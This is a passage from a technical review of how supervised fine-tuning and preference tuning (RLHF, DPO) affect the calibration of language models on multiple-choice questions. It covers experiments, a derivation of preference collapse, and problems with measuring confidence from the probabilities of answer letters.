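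SFT generally made calibration worse on all three tests, especially when the training data was Alpaca, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Calibration nearly always got worse with further passes over the data. On MMLU, the model was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass over OpenAssistant, perhaps because it followed the prompt's instructions better, but further passes quickly made its calibration worse. SFT therefore doesn't necessarily harm calibration, and much of the damage seems to come from fitting a small dataset too closely.

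Zhu and colleagues found further evidence for this when they repeated the training with LoRA, which limits how much the model can change by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small number of added ones. Calibration was better with LoRA on all three tests, and further passes often changed ECE by only about 0.001. With LoRA, even Alpaca improved calibration on MMLU in the first pass.

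The researchers suspect that Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant because its responses are less varied, since a model generated all of them from a few seed tasks. A map of the responses by meaning showed Alpaca's in tight clusters and OpenAssistant's more evenly spread. But the datasets also differ in other ways, including who wrote them, and the researchers acknowledge that their explanation is mostly intuition. Separating the effect of machine-written text from that of low variety would require a varied synthetic dataset or a repetitive human-written one.

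Longer base training had the opposite effect. Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of base models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The 1.4-billion-parameter version became better calibrated on MMLU as training went on, apart from a slight deterioration at the end. Its accuracy hardly improved and stayed near chance, so the better calibration mostly means that its confidence fell to match its guessing. This is limited evidence about knowledge, but it shows that more training does not in itself cause overconfidence. The researchers think that the amount and variety of the training text explain the difference.

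Vicuna 7B, one of the models Xiao and colleagues tested, gives further, indirect evidence on SFT. They report an ECE of 0.142 for it and list it as a product of RLHF, but their appendix describes it only as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is SFT. If Vicuna had no RLHF, a model can be clearly overconfident without any preference tuning. They did not test the Llama 2 base model, so it is unclear how much of the error SFT introduced.

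### What preference tuning adds

Zhu and colleagues found that preference tuning added little miscalibration. They took the model already trained for three passes over Alpaca and trained it further with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used for RLHF. ECE did not rise significantly, and it did not worsen over three passes of PPO.

This is the best evidence that preference tuning is harmless, but the experiment did not compare the two stages under equal conditions. The preceding SFT run trained all the weights, while PPO used LoRA to save computing power, and the researchers' own SFT results show that LoRA limits the loss of calibration. PPO also began from their worst-calibrated model and reused the Alpaca instructions, so it may have had less room to do harm than in a well-calibrated model. The preferences came from GPT-4's rankings of responses by three models, not from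 people. The result shows that a light round of RLHF need not make an overconfident model worse, but it leaves open what a full round would do to a well-calibrated one.

Nakkiran and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. Because all three share a base model, differences in base training cannot explain the result.

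However, they measured confidence as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning rather than as the probability of an option letter, so their result does not directly contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that SFT harms calibration on MMLU. SFT could leave a model's written answers calibrated while distorting the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Different SFT data or fewer passes could also explain the difference.

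Xiao and colleagues used option letters to measure the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B as a base model, after SFT and after DPO, using the Allen Institute for AI's public Tulu 3 training recipe. After DPO, the ECE was 0.195 on 2,000 questions from MMLU and two other benchmarks. They attribute the loss of calibration to preference tuning. Following one model through training is the right design for this question, but the study covers only one model family.

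The model link in their appendix leads to the final Tulu 3 model, which the Allen Institute trained further after DPO, using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If this is the version they tested, some of the 0.195 in the last measurement may come from that extra stage.

Their four models can also be compared with each other, using the error rate as before:

| Model | Post-training | ECE | Error rate | ECE as a share of error rate |
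|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | SFT | 0.142 | 0.566 | 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | SFT and DPO | 0.156 | 0.379 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | SFT and DPO, possibly more | 0.195 | 0.377 | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | SFT and DPO | 0.201 | 0.367 | 55% |

The model with only SFT is the least overconfident by this measure, even though its ECE is close to OLMo 2's. The pattern is the same on a separate set of 2,000 science questions, where Vicuna's share is 18% and the others' are between 39% and 55%. These results are consistent with DPO adding overconfidence to whatever SFT has caused. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because the four models have different base models and SFT data, and Xiao and colleagues chose them for their poor calibration.

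These experiments are much stronger evidence that post-training as a whole harms calibration on lettered questions than that preference tuning alone does. OpenAI's own measurement and results from over a dozen open-weight models by several developers support the first claim. The second depends mainly on two DPO comparisons, one of which did not use letters, and one RLHF experiment is evidence against it. More experiments like Xiao and colleagues' would settle the matter if they tested the base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of several model families on the same few thousand questions with the same prompt.

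### Exceptions

Xiao and colleagues report that the official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so they used the Tulu version instead. This may not be a real exception. Meta publishes both a base and a tuned model under that name, and Xiao and colleagues do not specify which one they mean, saying only that the official release does not correspond clearly to one of the three stages. Good calibration would be unsurprising in the base model. If they meant the tuned one, their finding is hard to reconcile with the ECEs of 0.118 and 0.167 in the six-model test, which are in the same range as those of models they call notably poor.

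Models that process images as well as text are a more substantial exception. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared two sizes of LLaVA 1.5 and one Qwen model before and after fine-tuning, on seven sets of questions about pictures. Calibration got worse on some sets but improved on more of them. However, the starting points were not ordinary base models. LLaVA 1.5 is built on Vicuna, so its language component had already been through SFT before the first measurement. The LLaVA comparison therefore shows that further training on a new kind of question can improve the calibration of a model that is already tuned.

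### What is known about the newest commercial models

Developers publish very little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine families have published results on dozens of benchmarks, but none has published calibration results in these documents. OpenAI did publish calibration plots for GPT-4, but did not do so again. The review is illustrative rather than exhaustive, and they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

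Several of the nine, such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, have public weights, so outside researchers could measure their calibration. For closed models, researchers depend on what the API returns, and in 2023 many chat model APIs returned no token probabilities. Tian and colleagues therefore sampled ten responses to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. The ECEs for five chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were 0.07 to 0.15 on trivia, 0.18 to 0.27 on science questions and 0.41 to 0.45 on TruthfulQA.

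Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with a method that reads the probability of the word "true" after a proposed answer, which suggests that OpenAI's API still returned some token probabilities for that model. Access to token probabilities from other companies' current models varies by provider and can change with each release.

Measuring how much calibration a model lost in post-training requires comparing it with its base model, which companies that sell closed models rarely make available. Even full access to the finished model would show only how well calibrated it is now. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), for example, reports calibration on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers to which the older GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were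 right only 55% of the time. That is a large improvement from one model to the next, but it doesn't show how post-training affected either of them.

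## Why does training on preferences sharpen a model's probabilities?

Measurements have not yet established how much overconfidence preference tuning adds to what SFT causes, but its objective gives a reason to expect some. Base training and SFT use log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match real frequencies. RLHF and DPO have a different optimum, in which the response that most raters prefer usually gets far more probability than its share of the votes. This optimum can be derived exactly, though real models often move only part of the way towards it.

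### Maximising reward alone

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a prompt with two possible responses, y and y′, where 51% of raters prefer y. A reward model that fits these votes scores y slightly higher, by about 0.04. If the language model writes y with probability q, its expected reward is

r(y′) + 0.04q

This rises linearly with q, so the best choice is q = 1, which means never writing y′, although 49% of raters prefer it. With any number of responses and no penalty, all the probability goes to a response with the highest reward, however small its lead.

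If 51% of the training examples contained y, log loss would instead be lowest at q = 0.51. Expected reward is a straight line, like the improper penalty described earlier, so it has the same flaw.

Training on preferences makes a model overconfident on multiple-choice questions. If the model gets one point for each correct letter, it scores highest on average by giving the most likely letter a probability of 100%, even if that letter is correct only 70% of the time.

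*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning raises the probability of any response that scores even slightly above the model's average. Because this happens at each update, a small advantage can eventually bring a response's probability close to 1.

### Adding the KL penalty

RLHF maximises reward minus a KL penalty that keeps the model near the reference model, so the optimum is less extreme than it would be with reward alone. We can work out how much less extreme in three steps.

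The first step is to fit the rewards. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

p = e^r(y) ÷ (e^r(y) + e^r(y′))

The reward model learns from raters' choices by log loss, so its best fit reproduces the share p of raters who prefer y. If 80% prefer y, its reward is higher than the other response's by ln 4, or about 1.39.

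The second step is to find the best policy for those rewards. For a single prompt, the objective is the sum over all responses of

π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))]

Now define a distribution π* that multiplies each reference probability by e^(r(y)/β) and divides by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Rearranging this gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. When we put that into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

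β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Because Z does not depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. This result appears in the paper that introduced DPO, and DPO's loss relies on it.

The third step brings back the raters. By the Bradley–Terry formula, e^r(y) is p multiplied by a quantity that is the same for both responses. That quantity drops out when the probabilities are rescaled, so

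π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this form, which is easiest to use as odds. The tuned model's odds of y against y′ are the reference model's odds multiplied by (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β), where p ÷ (1 − p) is the raters' odds.

### An 80/20 split

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer y, so the raters' odds are 4 to 1, and that the reference model gives both responses the same probability. With β = 0.1, the optimal odds are 4^10, or 1,048,576 to 1, so the model writes y 99.9999% of the time. With β = 0.01, the odds are 4^100, or about 10^60 to 1. With β = 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the model writes y 80% of the time, matching the raters.

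The optimal probability of y for other splits, again with an even reference, is:

| Raters who prefer y | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the two right-hand columns are the realistic ones. Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the model gives almost no probability to the minority's preference. They say that at β = 0.1, any majority above 70% gets over 99% of the probability. The formula puts that threshold lower, at about 61%.

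With an even reference, β acts like a temperature. Raising each share to the power 1/β and rescaling is the same as dividing its logarithm by β before softmax, so β = 0.1 sharpens the raters' distribution as much as a temperature of 0.1 would. The result extends to more than two responses if p is the share of raters who like a response best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which four options get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. At β = 0.1, the first option would get 99.996% of the probability.

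Raters disagree often enough for this to matter. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% between raters in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, that rate would imply a split of about 76 to 24, which β = 0.1 would turn into odds of about 77,000 to 1.

Some sharpening may be desirable. Slocum and colleagues point out that much of the disagreement is probably random error, in which case favouring the majority removes noise. A model that always writes the better response is also more useful than one that writes it 76% of the time. But a model can choose the better response without giving it a probability near 1, and a user who reads such a high probability as confidence will be misled.

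### Why a larger β is not a simple solution

Slocum and colleagues and Xiao, Li and colleagues both blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, because its weight controls both how spread out the model's probabilities are and how closely they follow the reference model. The penalty itself limits the sharpening, which comes from the reward.

The conflict appears when the reference model gives the two responses unequal probabilities. Suppose it favours y′ by 99 to 1, while 80% of raters prefer y. At β = 1, the optimal odds of y are only 4 to 99, so the tuned model writes the raters' favourite about 4% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are over 10,000 to 1 in favour of y. A small β lets the raters' preference outweigh the reference model's, but leaves almost no probability for the response the other 20% prefer. Soft Preference Learning, evaluated in a later section, weights the entropy part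 of the penalty separately for this reason.

Reference models usually assign uneven probabilities to written responses. Xiao, Li and colleagues generated random pairs of responses with Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, OPT 1.3B, and compared the two probabilities in each pair. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is the cause, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks rapidly as the text gets longer.

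### What the formula assumes

The odds of a million to one assume an even reference, training that reaches the optimum, and rewards that reproduce the raters' shares. In practice, training stops after a limited number of updates, and reward models often overfit their comparisons. If overfitting doubles every difference in reward, an 80/20 split looks like 94/6. Part of β's role would then be to correct the scale of the rewards, as Xiao, Li and colleagues observe.

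The derivation also assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example in which it can't. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable parameter, which raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the second. If most of the data compares the first response with the third, DPO makes the first more likely and the second less likely, although the second is the best. A real language model has billions of parameters, but it still can't set the probability of every possible response separately. The result of DPO therefore depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and the model may become more confident in the wrong response.

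### When each pair has only one label

The 80/20 example assumes that many raters judge the same pair. Preference datasets usually contain only one judgement per pair, so they don't record the disagreement that would limit the sharpening.

DPO's loss depends on how much further the preferred response has moved from the reference model than the rejected one. Call this gap g, measured as a difference in log-probabilities. For one pair with one label, the loss is

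ln(1 + e^(−βg))

If 80 out of 100 raters prefer y, the 20 who disagree contribute a loss that rises with g. At β = 0.1, the average loss is lowest at g = 13.9, so e^g is again 4^10. With a single label, nobody disagrees, so the loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as g grows, from 0.693 at g = 0 to 0.223 at g = 13.9 and 0.007 at g = 50.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that when preferences are deterministic, the ideal gap is infinite and the KL penalty no longer constrains the model. This argument comes from the researchers who proposed IPO, an alternative loss with a finite target for the gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that even IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can still move far from their reference values.

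Two things slow the growth of the gap. First, the loss flattens out as the gap widens. At β = 0.1 and g = 50, the push on the pair is only about one seventy-fifth of what it was at the start. A larger β pushes harder at first but fades at a smaller gap, which limits the change. Second, the rest of the data probably slows the growth too. If similar pairs have opposite labels, the model can't widen the gap on both unless it memorises them individually, which becomes easier with repeated passes.

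*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much DPO can widen the gap between two responses' log-probabilities. Both responses correctly work out how long a printer needs for 200 pages, and a reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. Before DPO, their log-probabilities were −14.3 and −43.4, a difference of 29. Afterwards they were −121.5 and −443.2, a difference of 322. If the two scores were Bradley–Terry rewards, the formula with β = 0.1 would have widened the difference by only 0.4. DPO trains only on which response won, so the size of the reward difference has no effect.

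### The squeezing effect

The preferred response in that example also became much less likely, though DPO is supposed to favour it. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, which grows if both probabilities fall and the rejected one falls faster. Since probabilities must sum to one, some other response became more likely.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the lost probability to what they call the squeezing effect, which softmax produces when training pushes a response down. Lowering one option's log-probability reduces its logit and raises all the others, each in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of those others gets the largest increase and can take probability from every other option.

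A calculation with four options makes this concrete. It applies one large update directly to the logits, first to push down D, the least likely option, and then, from the same starting point, to push down A instead:

| Option | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.806 | 0.596 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| C | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| D | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

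Pushing down D frees less than 2 percentage points, but A gains nearly 11 because B and C also shrink. Pushing down A instead makes the distribution more even. Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected response was already unlikely. Such rejected responses are common in DPO, because the responses often come from people or other models rather than from the model being trained.

DPO also pushes the preferred response up. In the four-option setting, the two pushes' effects on the other two logits cancel exactly, so only the preferred and rejected logits change. Longer responses soon diverge, after which their tokens follow different text and the effects no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect only for a simple classifier and acknowledge that it is more complicated in a language model.

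Their experiments suggest that it does occur there. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including the preferred and rejected responses, rewordings of both and unrelated sentences. None of these became more likely during DPO, although the gap between preferred and rejected responses grew. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

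Ren and Sutherland also tested this explanation by first training a model by SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. As predicted, the probability of the most likely tokens then rose more slowly, and other responses lost less probability. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's responses to the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time.

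*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which preferred responses lose probability even at the exact minimum of the DPO loss, so the training process is not the only possible cause. The model in this case cannot set every reward separately, so it wrongly assigns a high reward to a response outside the data. The paper concludes that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting.

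### Does measured overconfidence follow the formula?

In experiments, the log-odds that tuning adds depend on β much more weakly than the formula implies. Under the formula, they would be proportional to the strength of the raters' preference divided by β, so halving β would double them.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) trained Mistral 7B with DPO at three values of β, using one pass over 3,000 preference pairs, and tested the results on 22,267 questions. Lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05 raised ECE from 0.370 to 0.389 and raised the first-token margin, which measures how far the model's top choice leads, from 3.79 to 4.07. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but quartering β should have quadrupled DPO's contribution to the margin, and the margin as a whole grew by only about 7%.

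If the margin is a difference between logits, the formula can fit these figures only if the model started with a margin of about 3.7 and DPO added less than 0.4, even at the lowest β. Alternatively, DPO may have added more, but by an amount that hardly depended on β. That would be plausible for such a short run, because β limits DPO's effect only once the pairs are well separated. Either way, the choice of β explains little of an ECE near 0.38.

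RLHF gives a similar result. Xiao, Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO and measured an average entropy of 1.05 at β = 1, 1.01 at β = 0.5 and 0.92 at β = 0.1. Entropy fell by only about an eighth, although under the formula the reward's effect on the log-odds would grow tenfold. For OPT 1.3B the entropies were 1.84, 1.79 and 1.85, with no trend. The entropy of free text is a less direct test than option probabilities. But the KL divergence from the reference model was at most 0.05 in every run, so training had barely changed the models.

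The evidence on training length is also mixed. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, DPO models kept growing more confident in their most likely tokens over eight passes through the data. Ren argues in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) that squeezing intensifies late in training because the rejected responses have become very unlikely by then. Yet Zhu and colleagues found no increase in ECE over three passes of PPO. This may be because they used LoRA and started with a model that was already overconfident. PPO also samples its responses from the model itself, which should weaken squeezing.

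A comparison by Xie and colleagues tests the more basic claim that log loss and reward lead to different confidence. They trained Qwen3 4B on the same questions in three ways: SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to a prompt against each other. Two of their seven benchmarks use answer letters:

| Version of Qwen3 4B | CommonsenseQA error rate | CommonsenseQA ECE | HellaSwag error rate | HellaSwag ECE |
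|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.204 | 0.182 |
| SFT | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.087 | 0.040 |
| GRPO | 0.198 | 0.189 | 0.146 | 0.137 |
| DPO | 0.182 | 0.172 | 0.107 | 0.100 |

The SFT model was far better calibrated than the other two, as the theory predicts. But DPO and GRPO slightly lowered ECE instead of raising it, because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was very overconfident. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher accuracy, and the table supports them. ECE was about 90% of the error rate before training and about 94% or 95% after DPO or GRPO, so the models were even closer to complete certainty. The experiment shows that reward-based training fails to correct overconfidence where log loss does, but it does not measure how much overconfidence such training creates in a well-calibrated model.

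Some finished models are nearly as extreme as the formula predicts. In the six-model comparison described earlier, Gemma 3 4B was close to total certainty, while the Llama models were well short of it. Short training runs, small updates and imperfect rewards can all keep a model from reaching the optimum, but no published experiment has measured how much each contributes. None of these experiments vary the strength of the raters' preference either, which is the other half of the prediction.

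The formula also sharpens probabilities only where rewards differ. If every response earns the same reward, the optimum is the reference model's distribution. Raters of chat responses rarely compare an answer of just "A" with an answer of just "D", so the formula alone does not imply that the probabilities of answer letters will change.

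## Why would training on chat responses change the probabilities of answer letters?

Preference tuning on chat replies could make a model strongly favour one way of wording a recipe without changing the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D. If those probabilities do change, the effect needs an explanation, and researchers have proposed two. A third possibility is that some of the overconfidence comes from measuring letter probabilities when the model would have started its reply with something other than a letter.

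### Does collapse spread from replies to letters?

Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse generalises, meaning that a model that strongly favours one reply in each training pair will also strongly favour one reply in pairs it has never seen. On this view, the four answer letters are another set of alternatives, so the model puts most of its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

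They find overconfidence on letters after preference tuning but assume its cause. They never measure how far the same models have collapsed on chat replies, so their data cannot show that models that collapse more on replies are also more overconfident on letters. The collapse on letters is also far from complete, since their four models' ECEs were only 25% to 55% of what total certainty would produce.

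Another of their measurements suggests that a model can lose most of its overconfidence on answer letters while still ranking chat replies much as before. They counted how often a model gave the preferred reply in a chat pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The Tulu version of Llama 3.1 8B did so for 73.0% of pairs. After further training on exam questions, a remedy covered in a later section, it did so for 74.6%, while its ECE had fallen from 0.195 to 0.024. This is only weak evidence against a shared cause, because the count ignores how large the difference in probability is.

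If collapse does spread, the simplest mechanism would be a change in some part of the network that scales all the logits together, like a built-in temperature. Language models have a few "entropy neurons" in the last layer that work this way. These neurons have large weights but hardly affect which token ranks first, and they mainly make the whole distribution sharper or flatter. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified the ten clearest examples in each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, before and after post-training. The neurons were largely the same, with very similar weights. The paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence, and leaves the mechanism open. However, it compared the neurons' weights and not their activity, so the same neurons could still respond differently to a question after tuning.

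### Which answer, and how to phrase it

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, propose a different route. They split a model's uncertainty into two parts. Answer uncertainty is about which option is right. Format uncertainty is about how to word the reply, such as whether to open with a letter or with "Let's think step by step". If every response y to a question x has exactly one format F, then

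p(y | x) = p(y | x, F) × p(F | x)

If a base model opens its reply with an answer letter 30% of the time, and the letter is D in 60% of those cases, the probability of D as the next token is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If tuning makes the model open with a letter 95% of the time and changes nothing else, the next-token probability of D rises to 0.57, although the model is no more confident that D is right. The option probability, which is D's share of the total probability on the answer letters, stays at 0.60 because the format factor (0.30 before tuning and 0.95 after) cancels. It rises only if tuning also increases the answer factor (0.60 here).

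He et al. take each letter's probability among all tokens, so their confidence figures include the format factor. Without worked examples, their base models gave the letters little total probability and so looked underconfident. To separate the two factors, they also wrote the options as "(A)", "(B)" and so on, and ended the prompt with an opening bracket. The probability of the bracket measures the format, and that of the letter after it mostly measures the answer.

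One argument is that post-training mixes style with the answer itself, because a preference label doesn't record why the rater preferred a reply. Suppose a well-organised reply naming Paris beats a rambling one naming Lyon. The rater may have cared about the layout, the city or both, but training raises the probability of the whole winning reply relative to the losing one. Chat data could therefore affect a model's confidence in its answers even if most raters were judging style. The argument still depends on confidence learned on some questions carrying over to others.

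Their argument about SFT is less convincing. They say SFT pushes the model towards certainty because each example contains a single response, which gives that response a target probability of 1. But every position in ordinary text also has only one next token, and base models trained on such text are usually calibrated. Zhu and colleagues' SFT results suggest that single labels harm calibration mainly when a model overfits them.

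The experiments give better support. He et al. compared Llama base models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters with their tuned versions. In the plain layout, five worked examples changed how likely the tuned models were to open with a letter, but hardly improved their calibration. Tuning had changed the answer factor, and prompting did not reverse this.

He and colleagues also tested LLaMA 7B after SFT and after a further round of PPO on human preferences. Confidence on MMLU rose at both stages, regardless of what happened to accuracy or to the probability of the bracket. But Zhu and colleagues found no significant rise in ECE from PPO. The two results are compatible if accuracy rose along with confidence, but He and colleagues' result suggests that preference tuning on chat replies can change the probabilities of answer letters.

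Their most informative experiment controlled which part the model learned. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B to judge whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates, with the choices written as bracketed letters or numbers. They did this in three ways:

- **Format:** the loss counted only the opening bracket.
- **Choice:** the loss counted only the letter.
- **Mixed:** the loss counted both.

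They then tested all three versions on MMLU without worked examples. The Format version had about the same accuracy, ECE and confidence as the base model with five examples, but the Choice and Mixed versions were overconfident. Learning the answers to one narrow task, rather than learning the answer layout, therefore made the model too confident on unrelated exam questions. The model may have learned a level of confidence that suited an easy task and applied it to a harder one.

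This shows that overconfidence can spread under SFT, but only from letters to letters. The separation was also imperfect, since training on the bracket changed the probabilities of the letters and vice versa. He et al. call these schemes a proof of concept, because nobody knows how to separate the answer from the format in a long chat reply.

### When the first token is not the answer

The format factor cancels only if a letter at the start of a reply always stands for an option. But "A" can also begin a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C". This has little effect when a model puts nearly all its probability on the letters, but it can have a large effect when their total probability is small.

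Suppose a tuned model would open with "Sure" or some reasoning 98% of the time. The other 2% goes to letters meant as answers, with 1.4% on D and 0.2% each on A, B and C, so D's option probability is 70%. If 1% moves from the other openings to "A" as the first word of a sentence, D's option probability falls to 47% and A's rises from 10% to 40%. If 10% moves instead of 1%, the model appears to be 85% confident in A on every question of this kind.

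Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable letter differs from the answer a model then writes. They asked six tuned models to reply to MMLU questions with a single letter, and used a classifier to identify the option given in each written reply. The most probable letter and the written answer differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B, 35.3% for the 13B version, 13.2% for the 70B version, and between 9% and 15% for three models from Mistral.

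So half the time, the confidence measured from Llama 2 7B's letter probabilities was for an answer it would not have given in writing. Its written answers were also more accurate than its letter answers (41.0% against 34.9%). If confidence were the same for both, using the letters would therefore make the model look about six points more overconfident. In MMLU's moral scenarios subject, the model refused every question in writing, but its letter probabilities still produced an answer each time.

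Letter probabilities also change with irrelevant features of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a sample layout ending in "Answer: C", C was the most probable letter on about 85% of a set of opinion survey questions, compared with 32% when they simply instructed the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers were more stable than letter choices when the researchers altered the questions. The exception was a Mistral model whose letter choices matched its written answers and were about as stable.

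If this mismatch caused the overconfidence, making the model answer with a letter should remove it. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They started the model's reply with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", so the next token should be a letter. They measured calibration on MMLU with a variant of ECE that adapts its groups to the data, so the errors below are not directly comparable with the ECEs reported earlier.

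| Tuned model | Top token is a letter, normal start | Top token is a letter, prefilled | Calibration error, normal start | Calibration error, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 0.187 | 0.167 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest test. Prefilling made it answer with a letter almost every time, and its calibration error fell by more than a third but stayed well above zero. Part of the improvement probably came from accuracy, which rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. Qwen2 7B opened with a letter on most questions even without prefilling, and still had the largest calibration error of the four models. Mistral Nemo and Phi-4 often failed to give a letter even after the prefilled phrase, so their results are weaker evidence of what a complete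 fix would do.

Cappelletti and colleagues found that this problem accounts for only part of the error in tuned models. They did not test the base models, so their results cannot show how much it contributes to the loss of calibration in post-training.

### Preference tuning on the letters themselves

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (November 2026), Jia and Wu used DPO to train Qwen3 8B directly on answer letters instead of chat replies. The training data was 8,000 five-option questions from CommonsenseQA, with the correct letter as the preferred response and a random wrong letter as the rejected one. To study whether models come to rely on hints, they always marked the correct option in training with a note reading "(Reward: 5)". They did not measure calibration.

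After DPO at β = 0.05, with no notes in the test questions, the correct letter's logit was on average 14.9 higher than that of a randomly chosen wrong letter, which means odds of about 3 million to 1. When Jia and Wu moved the note to the wrong option, that option's logit was higher by 24.2 on average. Preference tuning can therefore make a model extremely confident in a wrong letter when it trains on letters directly. But chat data would not produce this kind of overconfidence, because it arose from training in which the notes always made the right answer certain.

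At β = 0.5, by contrast, A was the top-scoring letter on all 300 test questions, wherever the note was. The untuned Qwen3 gave the same result, so DPO doesn't explain it.

The scoring rule is a likely cause. For each letter, Jia and Wu took the highest logit among the first tokens of four spellings, such as the letter alone and the letter after a bracket. Spellings of different letters can start with the same token, and those letters then get the same score. The correct letter and the marked wrong one tied exactly on about two thirds of the questions. The saved training logs for β = 0.5 show that near the end of training, DPO had raised the probability of the preferred letter relative to the rejected one in every pair, if only slightly, but the scores did not reflect this change.

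The DPO models also began their replies with reasoning, and the test stopped them after eight tokens, before they reached an answer. The decomposition by He and colleagues may explain this. Both responses in every pair were single letters, so the loss did little to make the model open with a letter more often. DPO on letters mainly trained the answer factor, the opposite of the Format scheme.

Jia and Wu also trained Qwen3 8B only on the Alpaca instructions. The letter scores again favoured A on nearly every question, yet 76.3% of the model's written answers were correct. Anyone who had measured calibration from the letter scores would therefore have learned almost nothing about the written answers.

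### How to tell the explanations apart

Problems with reading the letters cannot be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B remained miscalibrated when it answered with a letter almost every time, and He and colleagues' tuned models were overconfident even when the prompt supplied the opening bracket. Nakkiran and colleagues also found poor calibration after DPO when they sampled written answers instead of using letter probabilities.

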